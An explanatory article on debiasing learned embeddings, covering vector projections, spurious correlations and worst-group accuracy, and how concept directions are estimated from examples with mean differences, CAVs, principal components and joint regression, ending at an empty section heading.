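# Debiasing Learned Embeddings and the Geometry of Feature Directions

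## Embeddings, feature directions and spurious correlations

An embedding is the list of numbers a trained neural network uses to represent an input such as a word, a photograph or a document. The network learns these numbers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any single one of them. But similar inputs tend to get similar lists, and a property that varies from input to input, such as the gender a word refers to or the background of a photograph, often corresponds to a fixed direction in which the numbers shift, called a feature direction. Debiasing an embedding means editing the numbers so that an unwanted property, such as gender in a system that screens job applicants, no longer affects what later software does with them.

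The idea developed from work on word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a public embedding, trained on Google News articles, that represents each of 3 million English words and phrases with 300 numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", as one would expect if gender had its own direction. It also gives roughly the same result as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer", so the regularity that lets software solve analogies also encodes a stereotype. To counter this, they found the gender direction and removed it from the words that ought to be neutral.

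### Vectors, angles and projections

A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same in two dimensions, where a reader can check it by hand.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For x = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), x·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so x has length √5, about 2.24, and u has length 1, which makes it a unit vector. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, here 2/2.24 or about 0.89. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

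When u is a unit vector, x·u measures how far x extends along u, and (x·u)u is the part of x that lies along u. Removing that part leaves

x − (x·u)u

which in this case is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the remainder with u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing of the direction is left. This operation is an orthogonal projection. It leaves any vector already at right angles to u as it was, and doing it a second time changes nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each word vector in just this way, into a gender part and a rest.

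Some properties take more than one direction to represent. A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few directions, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. To remove a subspace from a vector x, one chooses mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span it and subtracts the component of x along each.

The mean of a collection of embeddings is their entry-by-entry average. To compute the covariance of two coordinates, we subtract each coordinate's mean from its value, multiply the two differences for each input, and average the products over all inputs. A positive covariance means that high values of one coordinate tend to go with high values of the other.

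### Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the task label, written W, which a model should predict, and an attribute, written Z, which it should ignore. For example, suppose a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photographs sit on water. Here W is the type of bird and Z is the background. The network can score well by recognising water, but it will then fail on a duck in a forest.

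Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study spurious correlations. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. The two labels and two types of background make four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

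Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and attribute, was 60.0%. The average can be high even when accuracy in one group is low because they weight each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up a little over 1% of that data, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about one percentage point. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, because the network classified every training image correctly.

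Spurious correlations also occur outside datasets of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays and an image classifier that predicted "horse" from a copyright tag in the corner. Such failures are also called "shortcut learning" or the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Validation and test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, so a model that relies on it passes the usual checks before release.

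Worst-group accuracy is a better check, but somebody has to think of the attribute and label it, and the group that matters most is usually the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their validation and test sets to get stable estimates, which they could do because they built the images themselves. Delzer and Bender kept the minority groups scarce in validation, as they would be in practice, and found that choosing between models became unreliable. A good score also may not hold when the make-up of the minority group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed that make-up at test time, for instance by shifting the mix of bird species, and the performance of one otherwise strong method dropped by about 34.7%.

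### Models and datasets in the later experiments

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google text encoder of the same name, one of two pretrained models that come up repeatedly. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each training passage and trained the network to predict them from the text on both sides. The smaller of BERT's two main versions gives each token a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the surrounding text, whereas a word embedding of the 2016 kind gives a word the same vector everywhere. To classify a whole passage, users normally take the vector of a special marker at its start, though Devlin and colleagues caution that this vector doesn't meaningfully summarize a sentence without further training.

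OpenAI's CLIP embeds images and text in one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. The training raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text and lowers it for every mismatched pair in the batch. CLIP can then classify an image without labelled examples by embedding the image and a short description of each class, and choosing the description with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Spurious correlations still affect this method. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, applied CLIP to Waterbirds in this way, without training on the dataset, and measured 84.4% accuracy on average and 45.3% in the worst group.

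The later experiments draw mainly on four datasets.

- Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected from the web, holds 397,340 short biographies, with one of 28 occupations as the task label and a binary gender, inferred from pronouns, as the attribute.
- Waterbirds has the type of bird as its task label and the background as its attribute.
- CelebA, from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, contains about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities with forty labelled attributes each, of which Sagawa and colleagues took blond hair as the task label and gender as the spurious attribute.
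- FairFace, by Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, contains 108,501 photographs of faces, balanced over seven race groups, with race, gender and age labels from crowd workers.

The CelebA task is structured like Waterbirds, with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Sagawa and colleagues found an even wider accuracy gap on CelebA, with 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

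Bias in Bios also gives a reason to edit embeddings rather than just clean up the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies and trained occupation classifiers on what remained. The gap between men and women in how often the classifiers recognised their true occupation shrank but persisted. With averaged word embeddings as input, the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.86 to 0.71. Other words in a biography also correlate with gender, and no list of deletions covers them all.

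### A four-group example

A toy version of Waterbirds makes the later methods easy to compare. Each embedding has two coordinates, (x1, x2). The first is the task label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The second is the attribute, +1 for a water background and −1 for land.

| Group | Embedding | Share of data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (+1, +1) | 40% |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | 40% |
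| Waterbird on land | (+1, −1) | 10% |
| Landbird on water | (−1, +1) | 10% |

Half of the inputs have x1 = +1 and half have x1 = −1, so the mean of x1 is 0, and the same goes for x2. The covariance is therefore just the average of the product x1x2. That product is +1 in the two common groups and −1 in the two rare ones:

0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6

Each coordinate has a variance of 1, so the covariance of 0.6 is also the correlation coefficient between label and attribute. Someone who saw only the background and guessed the matching bird would be right 80% of the time.

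Giving each property its own axis is an idealisation, but it has some empirical support. Trager and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "a photo of a red car" is often close to the sum of a vector common to all the phrases, a vector for the colour and a vector for the object. The sum is only approximate. For example, the embedding of "green house" partly reflects the meaning "greenhouse", which neither word contributes alone.

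### What an embedding encodes and what a model uses

Two classifiers can use these four embeddings differently. One predicts the bird from the sign of x1 and is right in every group. The other predicts it from the sign of x2 and is right 80% of the time on average, but always wrong in the two rare groups. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a property can be read from embeddings. A probe trained to recover the background succeeds perfectly in both cases, because the embeddings are the same. Its accuracy shows that the embeddings contain the background, but not whether a model's predictions depend on it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which the embedding is changed to see whether the output changes.

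Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this test on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a given grammatical property, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

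| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest answer) | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

A probe can easily tell where a phrase starts, but removing that information doesn't reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Removing part of speech reduces it by a third. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to the damage, although six data points would be unlikely to reveal a modest one. The test covers only the layers after the edit, so it would miss the use of phrase boundaries if BERT processes them earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest it may. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points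 out that the test also assumes a procedure that removes the property and leaves everything else intact. This is hard to achieve, and to erase grammatical dependency labels, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of 768 directions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12%, so the drop is weak evidence that BERT relies on dependency labels in particular.

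Work on newer language models uses finer tools and finds the same separation between directions that reveal a property and directions that control the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a linear probe for truthfulness to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They broke the model's internal vectors into thousands of learned feature directions and ranked these twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 directions. Deleting shared directions flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of directions that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. This ordering held in every repetition, but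 the gap between shared and probe-only directions is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The shared directions were selected partly because the output was sensitive to them, and on held-out statements the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. The separation also varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds it in Qwen3 14B, where directions that reveal a word's parent category only weakly control predictions, but finds much less of it in two Llama models.

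A network can also use a property that a linear probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count shapes, then copied internal vectors from a run on one picture into a run on another. In the last layers, a linear probe on the vectors for the shapes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, yet swapping those vectors didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping changed the answer even though the probe did poorly. This is one small network on synthetic pictures, but it counts against treating a weak probe result as proof that a network doesn't use a property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear probe can read it, and how complex a probe must be to extract it. An embedding can satisfy linear guardedness, meaning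 that no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess, and still contain the attribute in a form that a later, nonlinear layer can use.

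## How a set of example inputs defines a direction

Editing a property out of an embedding requires finding the direction along which the property varies. This direction isn't apparent from the embedding's numbers, so researchers infer it from example inputs that differ in the property. Ideally the examples would differ in nothing else, but real examples always differ in other ways too. The four common methods for computing a direction from examples handle these other differences differently, so the directions they produce from the same data can differ by 30 degrees or more.

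### Principal components of word pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues computed their gender direction from defining sets, which are small groups of words that differ mainly in the property of interest. For gender, each set is a pair such as "she" and "he". They first checked how informative a single pair is. Crowd workers suggested words that are female or male by definition, such as "waitress", and words associated with a gender only by stereotype, such as "sewing" or "football". The researchers kept the 50 most frequent female and the 50 most frequent male suggestions of each kind, then labeled each word with the gender of the pair member closer to it.

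| Word pair | Accuracy on words gendered by definition | Accuracy on stereotyped words |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |

The right-hand column shows the bias that debiasing is supposed to remove. Most pairs classify stereotyped words like "sewing", which are not female by definition, almost as reliably as words like "waitress", which are. First names are the least reliable at classifying words that are gendered by definition, and they classify stereotyped words more reliably than those.

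The ten differences between paired words aren't all parallel, as they would be if gender were a fixed offset. Each pair has its own associations, and many words have more than one sense. For example, "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, and "man" can mean people in general. The word counts behind an embedding also come from a finite sample of text, which adds noise to every difference.

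Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined the pairs. Let μᵢ be the mean of the words in defining set Dᵢ. They subtracted μᵢ from each word in the set and collected the deviations from all the sets in one matrix:

C = Σᵢ (1/|Dᵢ|) Σ (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ

The inner sum runs over the words w in Dᵢ, and |Dᵢ| is their number. The first principal component of C is the direction along which the deviations are largest overall. For pairs this has a simple meaning. The two words deviate from their midpoint by half of their difference dᵢ, in opposite directions, so the first component is the unit vector g that maximises

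(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)²

Suppose we have just two pairs, with differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5). The sum of squares is 8 along (1, 0) and 0.5 along (0, 1), so the direction g is (1, 0), which accounts for 94% of the total. It mostly reflects what the two differences have in common.

The subtraction needs to happen within each set. Standard software for principal components would instead subtract the average difference, here (2, 0), from both pairs' differences. This would leave (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), and the first component would be (0, 1), perpendicular to the correct direction. Comparing words within a pair also helps with the word "male", which lies on the female side of the gender direction, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse". Only its position relative to "female" marks it as male.

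With the ten real pairs, the first component accounts for most of the variation, far more than the second. With ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions, the variation declines slowly and evenly from one component to the next, so the dominant direction isn't just a result of having so few pairs. The same formula also works for sets of more than two words, and one can keep several components, which suits a property such as religion that has more than two values.

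### The difference between two group means

Most data don't come in pairs. A photograph of a duck on a lake has no twin that shows the same duck in a forest. The simplest alternative is to average the embeddings of all the examples with the property, average those of all the examples without it, and subtract:

v = m₊ − m₋

As the groups grow, quirks of individual examples average out, but systematic differences remain, such as one group having more ducks than the other.

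*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the mean of all the examples from m₊. This gives the same direction as subtracting the other group's mean, because the overall mean lies on the line between the two group means. The goal was speed, and the method ran on average 46 times faster than training a classifier.

### The normal of a linear classifier

Training a classifier is the older and still the standard way to find a direction inside an image network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV, which is a direction found this way. To build a CAV for stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. For some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues found about 30 photographs per concept with a search engine. The analyst runs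 both sets through a trained network and records the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer produces for each picture. A linear classifier then learns weights w and an offset b so that w·a + b is positive for the activations a of striped pictures and negative for the rest. The CAV is w, the vector at right angles to the flat boundary between the two sides. Kim and colleagues used it in a test called TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's prediction of "zebra" responds to a small change in the activations along the stripes CAV.

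Training a linear classifier produces a normal vector even if the examples have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues warn that randomly chosen images also yield a CAV, but a meaningless one. The problem is worse in high dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 120 images at a time in layers that often had more than 100,000 activations, and a flat boundary can separate almost any 120 points in that many dimensions, however they are labelled. A perfect score on the training images is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept. Kim and colleagues retrained each CAV against new random images, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if the resulting TCAV scores differed consistently from chance.

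One can also replace the random set with a contrasting one, such as images of dotted and meshed textures when the concept is stripes. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV and use it to distinguish related concepts whose ordinary CAVs point in similar directions.

### Text prompts for a group minus neutral prompts

CLIP makes it possible to define a direction without any images. One embeds a prompt that names a group and subtracts a neutral version of the same prompt:

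v = T("a photo of a woman") − T("a photo of a person")

Here T is the text encoder, and in practice one averages v over several phrasings. CLIP's embedding of a phrase is roughly a sum of parts, so whatever the two prompts share should cancel.

But the group prompt may differ from the neutral prompt in more than the group it names. Suppose that the first coordinate is gender and the second is how specifically the prompt describes the person, with "woman" at (1, 1), "man" at (−1, 1) and "person" at (0, 0). Then woman minus person is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees off the gender axis, while woman minus man is (2, 0), which lies on it. Subtracting the opposite group cancels more than subtracting a neutral phrase, but it only works if the property has an opposite. Schmalwasser and colleagues also mention methods that transfer text-defined directions to the activations of a separate image network,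 so that a CAV can be built without concept images. A direction defined by text may or may not match the way CLIP's image embeddings vary.

### Two opposite errors

The mean difference and the classifier can both go wrong, in different circumstances, and two small calculations show how.

Take the four-group example first. The attribute is the background, and its true direction is the second axis, (0, 1). Of the inputs with a water background, 80% are waterbirds at (1, 1) and 20% are landbirds at (−1, 1), so their mean is (0.8 − 0.2, 1) = (0.6, 1). The inputs with a land background have the mean (−0.6, −1). The difference is

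v = (0.6, 1) − (−0.6, −1) = (1.2, 2)

which is 31 degrees off the attribute axis. Pictures of water contain more waterbirds, so the "background" direction is partly a bird direction. More data won't help, because the tilt comes from the proportions of the groups.

A classifier trained to predict the background gets this right. The second coordinate alone separates the backgrounds perfectly, and putting weight on the bird would only make the fit worse. For a classifier fitted by least squares, one can check this with a formula. Let S be the covariance matrix, the table that holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Up to its length, the normal is

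w = S⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

that is, the vector that S turns into the mean difference. In the example S has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Multiplying it by (0, 2) gives (0.6 × 2, 1 × 2) = (1.2, 2), so w = (0, 2), exactly along the attribute axis.

In the second calculation nothing co-occurs with the property, but the noise is lopsided. Suppose that having the property moves an embedding by (1, 0). Unrelated noise has a variance of 1 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, plus 0.01 in every direction. The noise has the same average in both groups, so the mean difference converges on (1, 0), the correct answer. The covariance matrix of the noise has the rows (0.51, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.51), and S⁻¹(1, 0) is proportional to

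(0.51, −0.5)

The best linear classifier's normal is therefore about 44 degrees off. (Whether S describes the noise alone or all the embeddings makes no difference to the direction.)

This tilt helps to tell the groups apart. Along (1, 0), the two means are 1.4 standard deviations of noise apart, so if the noise is Gaussian, a threshold halfway between them classifies 76% of inputs correctly. Along the tilted normal, the diagonal noise almost cancels, so the means are 7.1 standard deviations apart and a halfway threshold classifies more than 99.9% correctly. But adding the normal to an embedding doesn't reproduce the property's effect on it. The second coordinate carries no information about the property by itself, and has a large weight only because it helps to subtract noise from the first.

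### From classifier-based to pattern-based CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove a general version of this result in two dimensions. Unless the extra noise runs exactly along the true direction or at a right angle to it, both logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs, classifiers that seek the widest gap between two groups) tend towards a tilted normal. The remedy comes from brain imaging, where researchers had noticed that a classifier's weights reflect noise as well as signal. It is to turn the regression around. A classifier predicts the label t from the activations a. Pahde and colleagues instead predict the activations from the label:

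a = t·h + b + noise

Fitting this by least squares is a separate, simple regression for each coordinate, and the slopes form the vector

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

They call h the pattern-based CAV. Now let t be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others, and let p be the share of examples with it. The variance of t is p(1 − p), and the covariance works out as p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋). The factors cancel and leave

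h = m₊ − m₋

The pattern-based CAV is the difference between group means, with a justification for using it. Its formula contains no inverse covariance matrix, and independent noise doesn't change its expected value.

The scale of the coordinates causes a separate problem for classifiers. Suppose a concept moves the activations by (1, 1), the noise is equal in all directions, and the classifier's normal also points along (1, 1). If the first coordinate is multiplied by 10, the concept moves the activations by (10, 1). Logistic regression with no penalty on its weights divides the first weight by 10, so its normal becomes (0.1, 1), which is 79 degrees away from the concept's direction. The mean difference becomes (10, 1) and still matches the concept. Rescaling all coordinates to a common range before training reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that people who compute CAVs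 commonly skip this step.

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on three image datasets in which they controlled the concept. The datasets were skin-lesion photographs with a timestamp pasted onto 1% of the melanoma images, hand X-rays with some images brightened, and synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. Because they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they knew how it changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network called VGG16, the pattern-based CAV was closer to that change than the SVM's normal was, while the SVM separated the two groups of images better. The test compares each CAV with a difference between activations, so it favours a method that estimates differences. That still seems the right measure for steering a model or removing a property. For deciding whether a concept is present in an image, Pahde and colleagues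 recommend the classifier.

Their argument covers only noise that is independent of the label. In the four-group example, the bird is correlated with the background, so a pattern-based CAV for the background is (1.2, 2), which still has the full 31-degree error. They list separating correlated concepts as an open problem.

### Joint regression on all concept labels

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, address exactly this problem by estimating all the directions together. Let Y be a table of labels with one row per input and one column per concept, and let E be the table of embeddings, both with their column means subtracted. For n inputs they compute

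B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀE/n

Here I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive penalty that keeps the estimates stable when labels are rare or strongly correlated (this is called ridge regression). Each row of B estimates how the embedding changes with one concept while the other labelled concepts stay the same.

In the four-group example, the two label columns are the bird and the background. Both YᵀY/n and YᵀE/n have the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). With α = 0, multiplying the second matrix by the inverse of the first gives the identity, so the background row is (0, 1), with no error. Comparing backgrounds among waterbirds gives the same direction, since water minus land is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). The penalty reintroduces a little of the confounding. With α = 0.1, the background row becomes (0.07, 0.87), about 5 degrees off. Joint regression is also correct in the example with lopsided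 noise because, like the pattern-based CAV, it predicts embeddings from labels.

Zhou and Gerych compared group means with joint regression on a large set of object photographs, using a multimodal language model's labels for 256 visual concepts on every image. They embedded the images with a fixed image-and-text model followed by a small trainable network, and measured overlap as the root mean square of the cosine similarity between different concepts' directions. The overlap was 0.171 with group means and 0.111 with joint regression on the same embeddings. Random directions in their 256-dimensional space would give about 0.06, so much of the overlap remained. It fell to 0.057 only when they trained the small network to push the estimated directions apart.

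Cleaner directions weren't always more useful. In one test, Zhou and Gerych added up an image's scores on ten named attributes and checked whether the total identified the right picture among 278. The right picture was in the top five 57.2% of the time with group means and 57.5% with joint regression. The rate rose to 72.8% after they also retrained the network. Group means still did better than their full method at detecting whether a concept is present. The chance that a picture with the concept outscored one without it was 0.907 with group means and 0.868 with the full method, because correlated concepts help detection and joint regression removes them.

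The regression can correct only for labelled concepts. Without the bird column, the four-group example again gives (1.2, 2). Zhou and Gerych acknowledge this limit and that labels from a language model contain errors.

### How much the answer depends on the sample

A direction computed from a sample changes when the sample does. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the concept examples fixed and redrew the random ones. They proved that with logistic regression, the variance of the concept activation vector, summed over its coordinates, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They derived similar results for SVMs and the mean difference. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples on images, tables, text and image-text models agreed with the 1/N rate. At that rate, using ten times as many random examples cuts the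 variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The mean difference was the most stable method for a given amount of computing time, and they recommend it for steering or bias mitigation that needs a reliable direction.

All the examples should also go into a single CAV. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) criticises the practice of dividing them among several CAVs, because each CAV then rests on less data and is noisier. Both studies find that a stable CAV doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score. The score counts positive responses, so it can jump when a response close to zero changes sign.

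Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how much repeated estimates of a concept's direction vary, using the same 60 images of each concept with 30 different sets of 60 random images. In the image network ResNet50, SVM-based CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40, or an angle of about 66 degrees. Mean-based CAVs reached 0.82, partly because the mean of the concept images is the same in every run. The two methods classified images about equally well (87% and 89%), so high accuracy doesn't determine the direction. The researchers recommend using at least 60 examples per concept.

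They also compared the methods and found average cosine similarities between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. They describe this as high, and Wenkmann and Garreau likewise report that different methods give similar vectors. These similarities correspond to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees, which are smaller than in the worst toy cases but too large to ignore when removing a single direction. In theory, the two methods agree in the simplest case, where activations within each group are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, because S⁻¹ then only rescales the mean difference.

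This work on variance does not test whether the direction is the intended one. With unlimited data, the mean difference in the four-group example converges to (1.2, 2) with no variance, whether or not that is the intended direction.

### What the examples have in common

Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, compared three ways to compute a gender direction in embeddings from a podcast recommender at Spotify. Using 9,500 female and 9,500 male users, they computed directions from group means, linear classifiers and principal components. They then ran three significance tests on each direction, checking whether women and men differed in their similarity to it, whether users related to it differently than to a random direction, and whether users related to it differently than random vectors did. The mean-difference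 and classifier directions passed all three tests, even after Beattie and colleagues retrained the recommender without gender as an input. The principal-component direction failed the third test and had a low cosine similarity to all the others.

The pairing is probably the cause. Users have no natural counterparts of the other gender, so Beattie and colleagues paired women and men at random. "She" and "he" differ in little besides gender, but two random listeners also differ in many other ways, and the first principal component follows whatever varies most. In the example with lopsided noise, random pairs put the first component 32 degrees off the true direction, tilted towards the noise, whereas the classifier's normal tilts away from the noise. Beattie and colleagues conclude that principal components should be used only with trustworthy pairs. Their result doesn't count against the construction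 of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which starts from matched words.

A classifier trained only on extreme examples can generalize poorly. Beattie and colleagues also trained classifiers on only the 400 users who lay furthest along the mean-difference direction. When the recommender did not take gender as an input, such a classifier was right about 96% of the time on its training users but only 74% on others. A classifier trained on a random sample of 12,000 users was right a little over 82% of the time.

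The direction also captures unintended similarities among the examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO photographs showed suits and ties. The direction can also encode position in the image. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built CAVs from images with stripes only on the left, and the vectors represented stripes on the left rather than stripes in general.

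The examples without the concept matter as much as the examples with it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the negative set, the classifiers behind these CAVs were right only 50 to 65% of the time. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. But the CAVs for opposite findings, such as regular and irregular vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other CAV. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because the two shared a negative set, in which case both vectors would largely represent "has visible vessels". They concluded that neither version was fit for interpreting the model, even though the second had higher accuracy, which is the usual check.

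### Layers and entangled concepts

A CAV belongs to one layer, and there is generally no equivalent vector in the next. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding the first in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second in the later one. They prove that this requires the computation between the layers to be linear, except for a part that repeats exactly each time the first vector is added. Real networks don't meet this condition. Many replace negative numbers with zero between layers, so adding 1 to an activation of −1 changes nothing downstream, while adding 1 to an activation of 1 has its full effect. Nicolson and colleagues searched directly for a vector in a later layer of ResNet50 that would match a stripes CAV from an earlier one, and even the best they found left an error. CAVs from different layers can also support different conclusions. Stripes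 appeared to matter for recognising tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones, although a linear classifier could detect stripes with more than 96% accuracy in every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers before drawing a conclusion about the model.

Concepts can also be entangled, so that a vector labelled with one concept represents another as well. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and trained a separate network on each of three versions of the dataset. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity when colour and shape were independent, but a small positive similarity when triangles were the only red shapes. In the second case, TCAV also gave "red" a high score for the class of striped triangles, which suggests that the network relied on colour to recognise them. It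 probably didn't rely on colour, though, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set.

In the third version, all triangles and no other shapes were red, and the similarity between the two CAVs approached that of a concept with itself. No construction can separate the concepts in such data. Because their label columns are identical, joint regression cannot distinguish them, and its penalty splits the effect evenly between them. Finding separate directions would require new examples, such as a blue triangle or a red square, and a network that had learned to represent the two concepts separately.

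## How correlations in the data shape the angles between features

Two concept vectors may overlap because of the examples used to compute them, as when most photographs of water also show waterbirds. But the network may also have learned overlapping directions for the two properties during training, in which case no choice of examples will make the vectors perpendicular. The directions a network learns depend on how many properties it represents, how many dimensions it has, and which properties occur together in its training data.

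### The linear representation hypothesis

Most methods for finding or removing a direction assume some version of the linear representation hypothesis. In its full form, the hypothesis holds that a network's vector for an input x is approximately a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + … + a_M(x)v_M

Each v is a fixed direction for one property, and its coefficient a(x) is the strength of that property in x. The property can be a complicated function of the input, but the step from property to vector has to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that we should expect this because networks consist mostly of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can read a property in one step if the property has its own direction.

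People often use the same name for weaker claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three claims: that a linear classifier can tell a property's values apart, that changing the property always moves the embedding in the same direction, and that the embeddings of combinations are sums of parts. A classifier can succeed even when the embedding doesn't move in a consistent direction. Suppose that moving a waterbird from land to water shifts its embedding from (1, −1) to (2, 1), while the same move shifts a landbird from (−1, −1) to (−2, 1). The sign of the second coordinate always gives the background, but the shifts are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which are 53 degrees apart.

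The evidence that a property corresponds to a single direction is mixed, and much of it depends on how researchers define the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Some properties aren't single directions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes up two dimensions, so projecting out one direction can't remove it. In two other language models, the relation between a country and its capital is linear, but the relation between a company and its CEO isn't. The difference seems to correlate with how often the two names appear together in the training text.

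The survey treats such counterexamples as refuting the claim that all features are linear. The weaker claim that some features are linear is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always exclude any feature that turns out not to be. The survey therefore recommends stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time, and testing separately whether the network uses the direction. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that a linear direction is necessary but not sufficient for use by the network.

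### Why an angle depends on the inner product

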